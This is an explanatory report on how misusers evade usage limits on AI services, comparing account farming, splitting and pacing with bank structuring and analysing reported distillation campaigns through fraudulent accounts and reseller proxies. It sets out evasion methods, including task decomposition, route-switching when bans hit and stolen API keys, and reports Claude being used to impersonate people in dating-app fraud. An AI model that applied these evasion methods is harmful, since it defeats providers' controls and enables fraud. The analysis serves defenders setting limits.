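# How misusers evade fixed usage limits on AI services, and what financial structuring teaches about it

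## What usage limits and cash-reporting thresholds do

Companies that sell access to AI models set usage limits, which cap how much each account may use in a minute, day, week or month. Once an account reaches its limit, the service refuses or slows further requests until the allowance resets. For banks, a cash-reporting threshold is the amount of cash above which they must report a transaction to the government, though the transaction may still go ahead. In the United States, the threshold is $10,000.

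Bank customers have long divided large amounts of cash into smaller deposits so that the bank files no report. This is legally called structuring, and it is a crime in itself. Someone who wants more from an AI service than one account allows can try something similar by spreading their use over more accounts or more days. Whether the banks' experience is a good guide for setting usage limits depends on how usage limits and cash-reporting thresholds work, and on some points they work quite differently.

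### How an AI service counts use

A service can measure usage in requests or tokens. A request is one message to the model, sent by a person through an app or by a program through an API (application programming interface, which lets one piece of software call another). A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. Counting only requests would treat a one-line question the same as a 300-page document, so providers usually count both.

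Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, counts by the minute. In Anthropic's *Rate limits*, its guide for developers, each customer organisation has separate ceilings on requests, input tokens and output tokens, plus a monthly cap on spending. The figures depend on the organisation's usage tier. For Claude Fable 5.2, one of the company's newest models, they are:

| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute |
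| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | $500 | 4,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 1,500,000 | 300,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 4,000,000 | 800,000 |

The spending cap stops a long job well before the per-minute limits do, so the per-minute limits mostly restrain bursts. An organisation on the Start tier that used 100,000 output tokens every minute for 30 days would use 4.32 billion. Its $500 spending cap would cover that only if a million output tokens cost less than 12 cents, and leading models cost dollars. From Build to Scale, the request limit rises by less than a third, while the spending cap rises 200-fold.

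Anthropic automatically assigns organisations to tiers based on their usage history and account standing, and moves them up over time. New organisations may start on an Evaluation tier, which has lower limits than any in the table. The company describes this tier as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. Customers who buy the same models through Amazon's cloud business, AWS, begin on the Start tier and move up by paying their invoices. AWS's own *Rate limits* refers readers to Anthropic's page for the figures.

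What a usage limit counts can matter as much as its size. Anthropic does not count most input that a customer has stored for reuse (cached input), so an organisation with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if four-fifths of its input comes from the cache. The limit applies to the whole organisation, not to each user or project. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute holds one project to 30,000. The customer may set project limits that add up to more than 40,000, but the total limit does not change. Dividing work inside one organisation therefore does not raise the limit, though a second organisation would have its own.

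Other services use longer windows. OpenAI and Google have used daily limits for developers alongside per-minute ones, and chat and coding subscriptions often limit usage over several hours or a week. Limits of 100 requests a day and 700 a week permit the same weekly total, but the weekly limit lets a user send all 700 on Monday.

### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a token bucket, a standard method from computer networking. The bucket's tokens are different from tokens of text, so "credits" is a clearer word for them. Each account has a bucket that holds at most *B* credits and gains *r* credits a second. Each request uses credits, which the service deducts before answering. If the bucket doesn't hold enough, the service refuses the request.

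For example, a bucket might hold up to 5 credits, gain one every 10 seconds, and lose one with each request. A user who has been away starts with 5 credits and sends 5 requests at once, which all go through and empty the bucket. A sixth request 4 seconds later fails because the bucket holds only 0.4 of a credit. At 10 seconds it holds one credit, so a request goes through. If the user then leaves, the bucket is full again at 60 seconds. It gains nothing after that, so a user who sends no requests all afternoon still has only 5 credits in the evening.

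A user can make at most *B* + *rT* requests in *T* seconds, which is the full bucket plus the credits added in that time. In the example, that comes to 5 + 6 = 11 requests in a minute, 365 in an hour and 8,645 in a day. The 5 credits in the full bucket nearly double the total for one minute but add less than 0.1% to the total for a day, so *B* matters mainly for bursts and *r* determines long-run use. Depending on the size of the bucket, a limit of 60 requests a minute can allow a burst of 60 followed by a wait, or only a steady one per second. Anthropic warns its customers that the stricter version may apply. In the example, a user who sends one request every 10 seconds, day and night, is never refused.

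### What a bank must report

The American duty to report large cash transactions goes back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires a bank to report every deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other payment in cash of more than $10,000. The bank files a currency transaction report (CTR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Under the eCFR's *§ 1010.306 Filing of reports*, it has 15 days to file, so the money can be in the account well before the government learns of it. The eCFR's definition of a transaction in currency covers only physical cash, not cheques or wire transfers.

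The eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000, in or out, within one business day. Aggregation means adding up activity before comparing it with a threshold. All the bank's domestic branches count as one institution, and night, weekend and holiday deposits count toward the next business day. Three deposits of $4,000 on one day therefore count as $12,000, and so do deposits of $4,000 on Saturday, Sunday and Monday. Deposits into different accounts are also added together. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses* (2012) gives the example of a person whose cash deposits in one day total $11,000, of which $5,000 went into a personal account. But the total resets each business day and includes only one institution's transactions.

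The suspicious activity report, or SAR, depends on a bank's judgement. A bank must file one for transactions of $5,000 or more if, among other grounds, it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they are designed to evade the reporting rules, as the law firm Davis Polk (2025) summarises the standard. In October 2025, FinCEN and four other regulators addressed deposits near the $10,000 threshold in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). According to *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, a transaction at or near the threshold does not oblige the bank to file unless there is some reason to suspect unlawful activity.

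Financial institutions filed about 21.5 million CTRs and 4.8 million SARs in 2025, according to a letter to FinCEN from leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026). The committee leaders also cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that law enforcement had opened only 5.4% of CTRs. They take this as proof that the threshold is too low. The finding is decent evidence that most reports go unread, but it does not measure deterrence, because a launderer who keeps cash out of the banks for fear of a report generates no report.

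### Does the $10,000 figure still stand?

As of December 2026, the cash-reporting threshold has not changed in more than fifty years, so inflation has steadily lowered it in real terms. There is considerable pressure to raise it.

In October 2025 a group of senators introduced the Streamline Act, which would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025). A House bill, H.R. 1799, would also raise the CTR threshold to $30,000, and would raise the main SAR threshold from $5,000 to $10,000. The House committee sent it to the full House by a vote of 30 to 24 (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Congress's record of the bill, *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), lists its last action in March. FinCEN left the thresholds unchanged in its own 2026 proposed rule, but its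 director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July that the Treasury's leadership was discussing them (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026).

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on higher thresholds that would take into account how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Anthropic's tiers already work similarly, since a longer history brings a higher limit.

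Regulators can also lower the threshold. Some money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must now report cash transactions from $1,000 through $10,000, as Blankenship describes in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026).

### Structuring in law

FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the federal bank supervisors' manual for examiners, gives the legal definition of structuring. A person structures by conducting or attempting "one or more transactions in currency" in order to avoid a CTR, regardless of the amount, the method, or the number of institutions or days involved. The person may act alone, with others or on behalf of others.

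Every part of this definition except the last is very broad. The transactions need not add up to more than $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. Because "one or more" includes one, somebody with $12,000 in cash who deposits $9,500 and keeps the rest at home, purely to avoid a report, has structured. The money need not come from crime. Only the purpose requirement narrows the definition. FFIEC warns examiners not to assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday; the bank should look at the account's history and at what it knows of the customer. A shopkeeper, for example, may simply be depositing the cash from the till.

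The law has two layers. The first is a mechanical rule that adds up one day's cash at one bank, and anyone can work out how to stay below its threshold. The second prohibits deliberately staying below that threshold to avoid a report, whatever the amount. Usage limits work like the first layer. If a provider has an equivalent of the second, it is in the terms of use.

### Splitting, account farming and pacing

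Splitting means dividing a large quantity of money or usage into parts that each stay below a limit. AUSTRAC, the Australian financial-crime regulator, gives a worked example in *Reporting structuring*, its guidance from before the country's March 2026 reforms. A customer named Cerise deposits A$4,000 in cash and, later that day, A$7,000. The next day she buys a bank cheque with A$6,500 in cash and deposits another A$9,000. No single transaction reaches Australia's A$10,000 threshold, but she has moved A$26,500 in two days, and the bank finds that her known income is mostly social security. It reports her as suspicious. With the same figures in US dollars, the American aggregation rule would have required a report for each day, whether or not anyone suspected her. Similarly, on an AI service with a limit of 100 requests a day, a user who wants to make 180 requests could send 90 through a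 personal account and 90 through a work account.

Account farming is splitting on a larger scale, using accounts that one party creates or buys for the purpose. Money launderers do it by hiring people, called "smurfs" in banking slang, to make small deposits. Ten smurfs with $9,000 each can deposit $90,000 in a day. The aggregation rule covers these deposits only if the bank knows that all ten are acting for one person. Similarly, one party that registers thirty accounts under thirty names can make 3,000 requests a day on an AI service intended to allow each user 100. Anthropic's Evaluation tier makes this less rewarding, because thirty new organisations may get only starter allowances instead of standard ones.

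Pacing spreads the activity over time so that no period exceeds its limit. A 1988 Treasury ruling, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 103*, describes a customer who came to the bank every day and bought between $9,000 and $9,900 of cashier's checks with cash. Each day's total stayed below $10,000, but over 20 business days the purchases would come to at least $180,000. The teller became suspicious because the customer sought out a different teller each time and did not like giving a name or address. On an AI service, pacing means making 100 requests a day for thirty days from a single account.

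The more accounts a misuser uses, the fewer days they need. At 100 requests per account per day, thirty accounts for one day, five accounts for six days and one account for thirty days all yield 3,000 requests. A misuser who has several accounts and can wait can choose whichever mix looks least odd.

Task decomposition sounds similar but is a separate problem. It means dividing a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, so that the provider's content checks allow all of them. It may take a dozen requests from one account in one afternoon, and no usage limit that users would tolerate is low enough to stop that. To counter it, a provider has to look at what the requests add up to. Usage limits can help against distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, because the provider's concern there is the number of requests, each of which may be ordinary.

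### Where the comparison is inexact

Crossing a cash-reporting threshold triggers a report, whereas reaching a usage limit stops the service. A launderer who deposits $9,500 a day has completely evaded the CTR rule, because the money is in the bank and there is no report unless somebody grows suspicious and files a SAR. A misuser who keeps to 100 requests a day is still restricted by the limit on that account, and has to spend time or find more accounts to get any further. Evading the CTR rule therefore mostly succeeds or fails, while a usage limit can be evaded to varying degrees, with an effort that depends on how hard it is to obtain another account.

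A CTR is also more useful to an investigator than a record of a refused request in one company's logs, because it goes into a government database that collects reports from every bank in the country, where the investigator can compare it with others.

Structuring is a crime with civil and criminal penalties, whereas using extra accounts to get round a usage limit is usually a breach of contract, for which the provider's ordinary remedy is to close the accounts. Evasion may involve other offences, such as paying with stolen cards, but splitting the usage is not normally an offence. Spreading deposits over a month to avoid reports is a crime, but a provider wants customers to spread a large job over a month if that keeps them within the limit. Anthropic even advises customers to increase their traffic gradually and keep their usage consistent, since a sharp increase can itself trigger refusals.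 To forbid slow, patient misuse, a provider would therefore have to forbid the misuse itself rather than the pacing.

The CTR threshold exists to give investigators information, whereas many usage limits exist for reasons other than preventing misuse. Anthropic says its limits are meant to prevent abuse, manage capacity, share resources fairly among customers and keep customers from spending more than they intended. It does not say which limits serve which purpose, and a limit chosen to suit the supply of computing power may be far from the one that would hinder a fraudster. Limits set for these other reasons also give many people an innocent motive, or at worst a wish to save money, for opening a second account. An account that reaches its limit every day may belong to a criminal or to a small firm that has outgrown its tier, and the two can look the same in the usage figures.

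## Finding out whether limits are being evaded: the record from AI services

One account's usage figures rarely show whether somebody is evading a limit. To find out, a provider has to discover that one party controls several accounts, and outsiders have to rely on what the provider publishes. In 2026 AI companies published a good deal, much of it about distillation, which takes a very large number of requests. The reports cover only operations that a provider caught, so they show how people divide use among accounts but not how many people do it.

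### The campaigns Anthropic reported in February

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and the model's answer. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax collected over 13 million, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

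Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratories through internet addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata (the data sent with a request, apart from its text). Other companies that had seen the same operators confirmed some of the links. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and the metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers. Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Moonshot used several kinds of account, which made them harder to recognise as a single operation. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans. It detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

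Shared payment methods and coordinated timing are good evidence that one party was directing many accounts. Identifying the companies involved depends more on metadata that Anthropic has not published, so outsiders cannot check those identifications. For anyone studying usage limits, whether one party controlled the accounts matters much more than who that party was.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through reseller proxies, which pass their customers' requests to an AI provider through accounts that the reseller controls. The laboratories therefore did not necessarily open the accounts themselves. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The banking equivalent would be a firm that employs thousands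 of smurfs and hires them out to anyone with cash to deposit.

### Alibaba and the later cases

In June Anthropic made a bigger accusation in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. According to a Reuters report on Euronext's website, Anthropic told them that operators affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* says the operators wanted Claude's skill at software engineering and at carrying out long tasks with tools.

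By September the figure had grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. That period overlaps with the one in the letter, so adding the two totals would count some exchanges twice. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with an average of 640,000 a day in the letter's period. Either the campaign's daily volume more than tripled, or Anthropic later found spring traffic that it had missed.

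When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, which suggests that all three used the same resellers.

Anthropic also reported on other companies. DeepSeek, the smallest of the three in February, made over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days in July. Zhipu, a laboratory known abroad as Z.ai, rotated through 273 accounts in ten days. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 accounts, and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. No limit on SenseTime's accounts could have prevented this, because the requests had already been made by other people.

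### Replies, doubts and the US government's advisory

None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry. He attributed the accusation to anxiety about losing technological dominance and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common, and often legitimate. Tian's argument is about Anthropic's motives and whether distillation is wrong, so it does not challenge the numbers of accounts and exchanges.

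Fortune (2026) also asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic has something to gain from the accusation, because it wants the government's help against competitors and current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026). These are reasons to be cautious about words like "attack" and "theft", but weaker reasons to doubt the counts. Anthropic can take the counts from its own logs, though it still has to judge which accounts belong to a campaign.

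The American government backs the main accusation. In a September 2026 advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Anthropic has accused all of these except StepFun. The agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own data, so their support may not be fully independent. They also got at least one date wrong. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September.

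The agencies describe companies that deliberately spread their requests over many routes. These companies send some requests directly to the AI provider and others through cloud companies, reseller proxies or aggregators. Aggregators offer many providers' models through one connection and hide details of the user. If a provider blocks one route, the requests automatically move to another. The companies also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

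The agencies say that the companies use the proxies to get around regional restrictions, breach terms of use, evade safeguards and make their traffic harder to trace. The agencies do not list evading usage limits as a motive, but they advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum, which suggests that at least some accounts run into limits.

Nobody has measured how much Chinese AI has benefited from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure this. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank that regards the practice as a serious threat, explains why the benefit is hard to measure. A researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the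 model nor the data.

### How much each account was used

Dividing exchanges by accounts gives a rough idea of how heavily each account was used. The table uses figures from Anthropic, which gives most of them as "over" or "nearly" a round number.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account | Per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (February report) | Not given | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 | Unknown |
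| Alibaba (June letter) | 45 days | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba (peak) | 1 day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Zhipu (one operation) | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,820 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot (customers' requests) | 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |

The daily figures range from 6 to 860, and even 860 is plausible. A coding assistant sends a new request after almost every step it takes, so one developer who leaves it running can produce hundreds of requests in a day.

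The two Alibaba rows differ by a factor of more than 30, probably in large part because of how the accounts were counted. The 25,000 includes every account that took part during the 45 days, even if Anthropic banned it on its second day. If only 3,500 accounts were working at any one time, the 640,000 exchanges a day would come to about 183 per working account, and the average account would have lasted just over six days. The 3,500 comes from the campaign's peak, so this is only an illustration, but an average over a whole campaign will always understate the daily use of a live account if accounts keep getting banned.

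The February average also combines companies with very different usage per account. Moonshot made its 3.4 million exchanges through only "hundreds" of accounts. If it had 500, they averaged about 6,800 exchanges each, ten times the overall average. With 999, they would have averaged about 3,400. Without Moonshot, the overall average falls to roughly 560. A provider that looked only for unusually heavy accounts would have had a much better chance of noticing Moonshot than MiniMax.

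Resellers distort the averages in the other direction, since several customers may share one account. Anthropic investigated an account that had served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Moonshot's six requests a day may likewise be only part of those 5,380 accounts' activity.

### How many accounts the limits would have required

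A better test of whether usage limits drove the account farming is to calculate how many accounts the limits alone would have required. Alibaba's campaign, described in the June letter, is the best candidate because Anthropic reported the number of exchanges, the number of accounts and the dates. The limits on Anthropic's current Start tier for Claude Fable 5.2 can stand in for those on Alibaba's accounts, but only roughly, because Alibaba mostly used older models and some of its accounts may have been on lower tiers or subscriptions.

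The request limit alone would not have prevented Alibaba from running its distillation campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, through a single account. One Start account may send 4,000 requests a minute. Alibaba's 640,000 exchanges a day come to about 444 a minute, and the 3 million on its peak day come to about 2,080 a minute.

The spending cap leads to a very different estimate of the number of accounts needed. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that February's 16 million exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens each. If Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges were of similar length, they would have totaled 270 to 720 billion tokens. At an average price of $5 per million tokens, they would have cost $1.35 million to $3.6 million. If each account spent $500, Alibaba would have needed 2,700 to 7,200 accounts. At an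 average price of $25 per million tokens, it would have needed 13,500 to 36,000.

Alibaba used nearly 25,000 accounts. The spending cap could explain all of them at the higher price, but it leaves most of them unexplained at the lower price. Discounts for cached input would reduce the number of accounts required, and lower starting limits would increase it. So the published figures rule out the request limit as the reason for so many accounts, but they don't settle whether the spending cap was the reason.

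### The size of the relay market

Reseller proxies, known in China as "transfer stations", have become a large business. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, confirmed 10,867 of their relay servers in eight days of scanning data, and that the number later grew to more than 80,000. The smaller count is better documented, with a breakdown by software and by hosting network. The larger one is a running total, so it may include servers that shut down before Team Cymru found others. Neither count shows how many accounts or resellers there are, since one reseller can run many servers and one server can use many accounts.

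Team Cymru looked more closely at a cluster of 304 relays in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong sent them about 14 terabytes of data. Seventeen relays passed traffic straight to Anthropic, sending it 58 times as much data as they received from it. The researchers could not see the requests, so they could not tell whether this was distillation. Ordinary programming could produce the same imbalance, because a coding assistant often resends long files and the whole conversation to get a short answer.

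Many of the customers are probably just people who want to use Claude or ChatGPT. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in a Beijing office building who advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. The link blog skybrian-links quotes a study of the relay market that found three main uses: cheap tokens, getting round regional restrictions, and distillation. Getting past a usage limit is not among them, although it may help make the tokens cheap.

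### Other reasons for having many accounts

Regional bans explain why the accounts were fraudulent. Anthropic refuses to sell to customers in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so Alibaba needed somebody else's account to make even one request, whatever the usage limit. But the ban alone does not explain why there were thousands of accounts, since one false account would have been enough to get around it.

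OpenAI and Google sell to some of the companies that Anthropic turns away. 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, summarises a July report in the Financial Times, according to which both have confirmed supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The American agencies nevertheless accuse Alibaba of distilling GPT-5 in late 2025. If Alibaba already had legal access then, a regional ban cannot have been its only reason to use other routes. It would still have had a reason to hide distillation, since the major providers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs.

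Operators also keep spare accounts because they expect to lose some. Alibaba had a second pool ready when Anthropic closed the first. Anthropic also banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator returned within days and later used subscriptions under new identities. An operator who expects bans would want many lightly used accounts even if there were no usage limits.

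Misusers sometimes spread work across accounts only to hide what it adds up to. The clearest published case of account farming unrelated to limits is in OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025), which describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. One conversation is nowhere near a usage limit, and OpenAI treats the behaviour as an attempt to avoid detection. It is closer to task decomposition than to splitting a large volume of use.

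Saving money is harder to separate from evading limits. Google's threat-intelligence group reported in 2026 that both state-sponsored hackers and criminals were registering accounts automatically to exploit free trials, and pooling accounts to share costs. Somebody who opens ten accounts for ten free trials is getting round a cap on free use, even if they never reach the limit that paying customers face. Subscriptions also have a cap. For a flat fee, a subscriber gets a usage allowance that would often cost far more at the metered price, and the cap stops one subscription from serving a whole office. A company that buys subscriptions in bulk to avoid the metered price is getting round that cap. Resellers can also profit from allowances that honest subscribers don't use up. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists dealers in unused quotas alongside account farms and sellers of false identities.

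Besides farming accounts, misusers can get past a limit by stealing a customer's API key, the code that identifies the customer's software to the service. Criminals whom Anthropic investigated stole a company's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A thief with a key gets the victim's allowance, which may be far higher than a new customer's, and needs only one account.

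### Evidence that limits were a target

Some evidence does suggest that misusers are trying to get around usage limits. Google's group describes automatic registration and proxy relays as ways to get past safety guardrails and billing constraints. Some billing constraints, such as the cap on a free trial, are also usage limits. Anthropic also suggested that DeepSeek was spreading its traffic partly to increase throughput, the amount of work done in a given time. Spreading requests over more accounts increases throughput only if something caps each account. However, this was Anthropic's interpretation of the traffic, and it concerned the smallest of the February campaigns.

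A fraud case from the September report also fits. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people, generating about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic says the studio used Chinese resellers both to get round the regional ban and to obtain and rotate access at scale. The accounts Anthropic banned included a "fleet of throwaway organizations", and each organisation on its service normally has its own limits. The studio could have had both aims, as could most of the other operators.

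Anthropic has so far published only totals, which cannot separate these motives, but a breakdown by account could. If operators were mainly evading limits, many accounts would stop just short of their allowance, much as structured deposits cluster just below $10,000, and operators would change accounts when the allowance ran out. If they were mainly preparing for bans, they would change accounts when the provider closed one, often with most of the allowance unused. Providers already have the logs to check this. The answer matters for setting limits because halving a limit would roughly double the number of accounts needed by an operator who is evading it. An operator with thousands of half-used accounts might not notice the change, in which case only ordinary customers would.

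## Working out what a limit costs an evader, and which harms it can restrain

A usage limit reduces a harm only if the harm depends on how much somebody uses the service. A fraudster who can write to 5,000 people a day instead of 10,000 will deceive fewer of them. Someone who wants help with one dangerous step in a laboratory may need only a dozen answers, so a limit of 100 requests a day would not stop them. Where volume matters, a misuser can get round the limit by obtaining more accounts, so how much the limit restrains them depends on what the extra accounts cost.

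### Harms that grow with volume

Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, the Chinese studio that ran the dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people and talk to at least 25,000 real ones. Claude wrote 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 for each real person. It wrote them one at a time, so with half the messages the studio could have kept up only about half the conversations. Under a limit of 100 requests a day per account, the studio would have needed nearly 1,700 accounts.

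Spam and mass phishing do not necessarily require many requests to a model. A criminal who sends the same email to a million addresses needs a model to write it only once. More requests are needed only if the messages have to differ, either because the criminal tailors each one to its reader or because spam filters catch identical ones. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) mentions a network of automated accounts that Anthropic banned for producing search-engine spam, which requires many different texts.

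An influence campaign needs many accounts on social networks, but it may need far fewer on an AI service. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to run automated conversations. If each had posted ten times a day, the campaign would have made 11,400 AI requests a day, which would require 114 AI accounts if each were limited to 100 daily requests. The operator needed ten times as many accounts on X, so X was in a better position than the AI provider to make the campaign expensive.

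Distillation takes a large volume, but much less than distillers have collected. CNAS compares the estimate for February's three campaigns, 150 to 400 billion tokens, with Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on 6.4 billion tokens of examples. On these estimates, the campaigns together collected 23 to 62 times as much as DeepSeek used. At the campaigns' length per exchange, 6.4 billion tokens would take about 260,000 to 680,000 exchanges. A limit that cut the February total by nine-tenths would still have left more than twice the 6.4 billion tokens. Anthropic's research also found that distillation brings significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns took. To restrain distillation, a provider therefore has to keep the total below a useful amount, and even a large cut may achieve little if the remainder is above that amount.

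### Harms that need only a few answers

One customer of a reseller proxy used Claude to draft a grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. According to Anthropic, the application was complete, with a central hypothesis, an experimental design and a statistical plan. The research was dual-use, meaning the same knowledge could help people weaken a virus or make it more dangerous, and Anthropic's automated content checks did not block the work. Anthropic doesn't give the number of requests, but a person working for an hour is unlikely to send more than 100.

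A long project can fit under an ordinary usage limit. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on avian influenza viruses with pandemic potential. If that was 3,000 messages in 30 days, one account with a limit of 100 a day would have been enough. Anthropic's content checks restrained this researcher more than such a limit would have, because they block this kind of work on the company's stronger models. The researcher had to use the weakest models, and Anthropic judged that those models gave mostly clerical help.

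It is harder to tell whether a usage limit can restrain computer intrusions. AI agents make many requests during a break-in, but the break-in is over once they have the data. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group, who went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A low limit might have made this take days, giving the victim more time to notice. But the same group of affiliates also stole millions of payment card records from a technology company, and criminals who expect to take that much can afford extra accounts.

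At 100 requests a day, a misuser with one account would need 27 years to make a million requests. A limit is therefore very effective against high-volume misuse from a single account, and the next step is to work out how much additional accounts cost.

### The cost of each extra request

Suppose a service allows each account *c* requests a day. A misuser with *k* accounts can make at most *k* × *c* × *T* requests in *T* days. Suppose also that each account costs *a* to obtain and lasts *L* days before the provider closes it. Over its life the account can make *c* × *L* requests. Dividing its price among them gives the amount that the limit adds to the cost of each request:

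*a* / (*c* × *L*)

An evader pays for the accounts needed to get around a limit on top of whatever the service charges for each request. In an invented example, an account costs $5, allows 100 requests a day and lasts 20 days. The evader can make 2,000 requests with it, so the limit adds $0.0025, or a quarter of a cent, to the cost of each. A million requests take 500 accounts, which cost $2,500.

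Spreading the work over a longer period does not reduce this cost. A misuser who runs 500 accounts at once for 20 days buys as many accounts as one who runs 50 at a time for 200 days and replaces each batch when it stops working. Pacing saves money only if it makes the accounts look more ordinary and so helps them last longer. But if the whole job has to be finished in four days, each account makes only 400 requests and the added cost rises to 1.25 cents per request, unless the misuser can sell the accounts afterwards or use them for something else.

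Whether a quarter of a cent matters depends on what the request costs and what it is worth. The estimates for the February distillation campaigns imply 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 4.7 to 12.5 cents at an average of $5 per million tokens. The limit in the example would therefore raise a distiller's costs by 2% to 5%. To double them, the provider would have to cut the limit to between two and five requests a day, which no paying customer would accept. But a short request of 1,000 tokens costs half a cent at the same price, so the limit would raise its cost by 50%.

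The dating-app studio would have paid about 24 cents in account costs for the 94 messages it sent to each person. That expense would not have stopped it if it earned even a dollar per person on average.

Resellers seem to think about bans in much the same way. CNAS found one relay platform that lists "ban cost" among its operating expenses. A company that budgets for bans will stay in business as long as customers cover the expense.

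### Who pays when a provider tightens the rules

A provider can try to change three quantities in the formula. In the example, halving the limit, halving an account's life and doubling its price all have the same effect on an evader, but they affect everyone else very differently.

| Change | Added cost per request | Effect on ordinary users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0.0025 | None |
| Limit falls from 100 to 50 a day | $0.005 | Anyone who needs more than 50 requests a day loses some |
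| Accounts last 10 days instead of 20 | $0.005 | None, unless the provider closes their accounts by mistake |
| An account costs $10 instead of $5 | $0.005 | Signing up costs more money or effort, once |
| All three | $0.02 | All of these |

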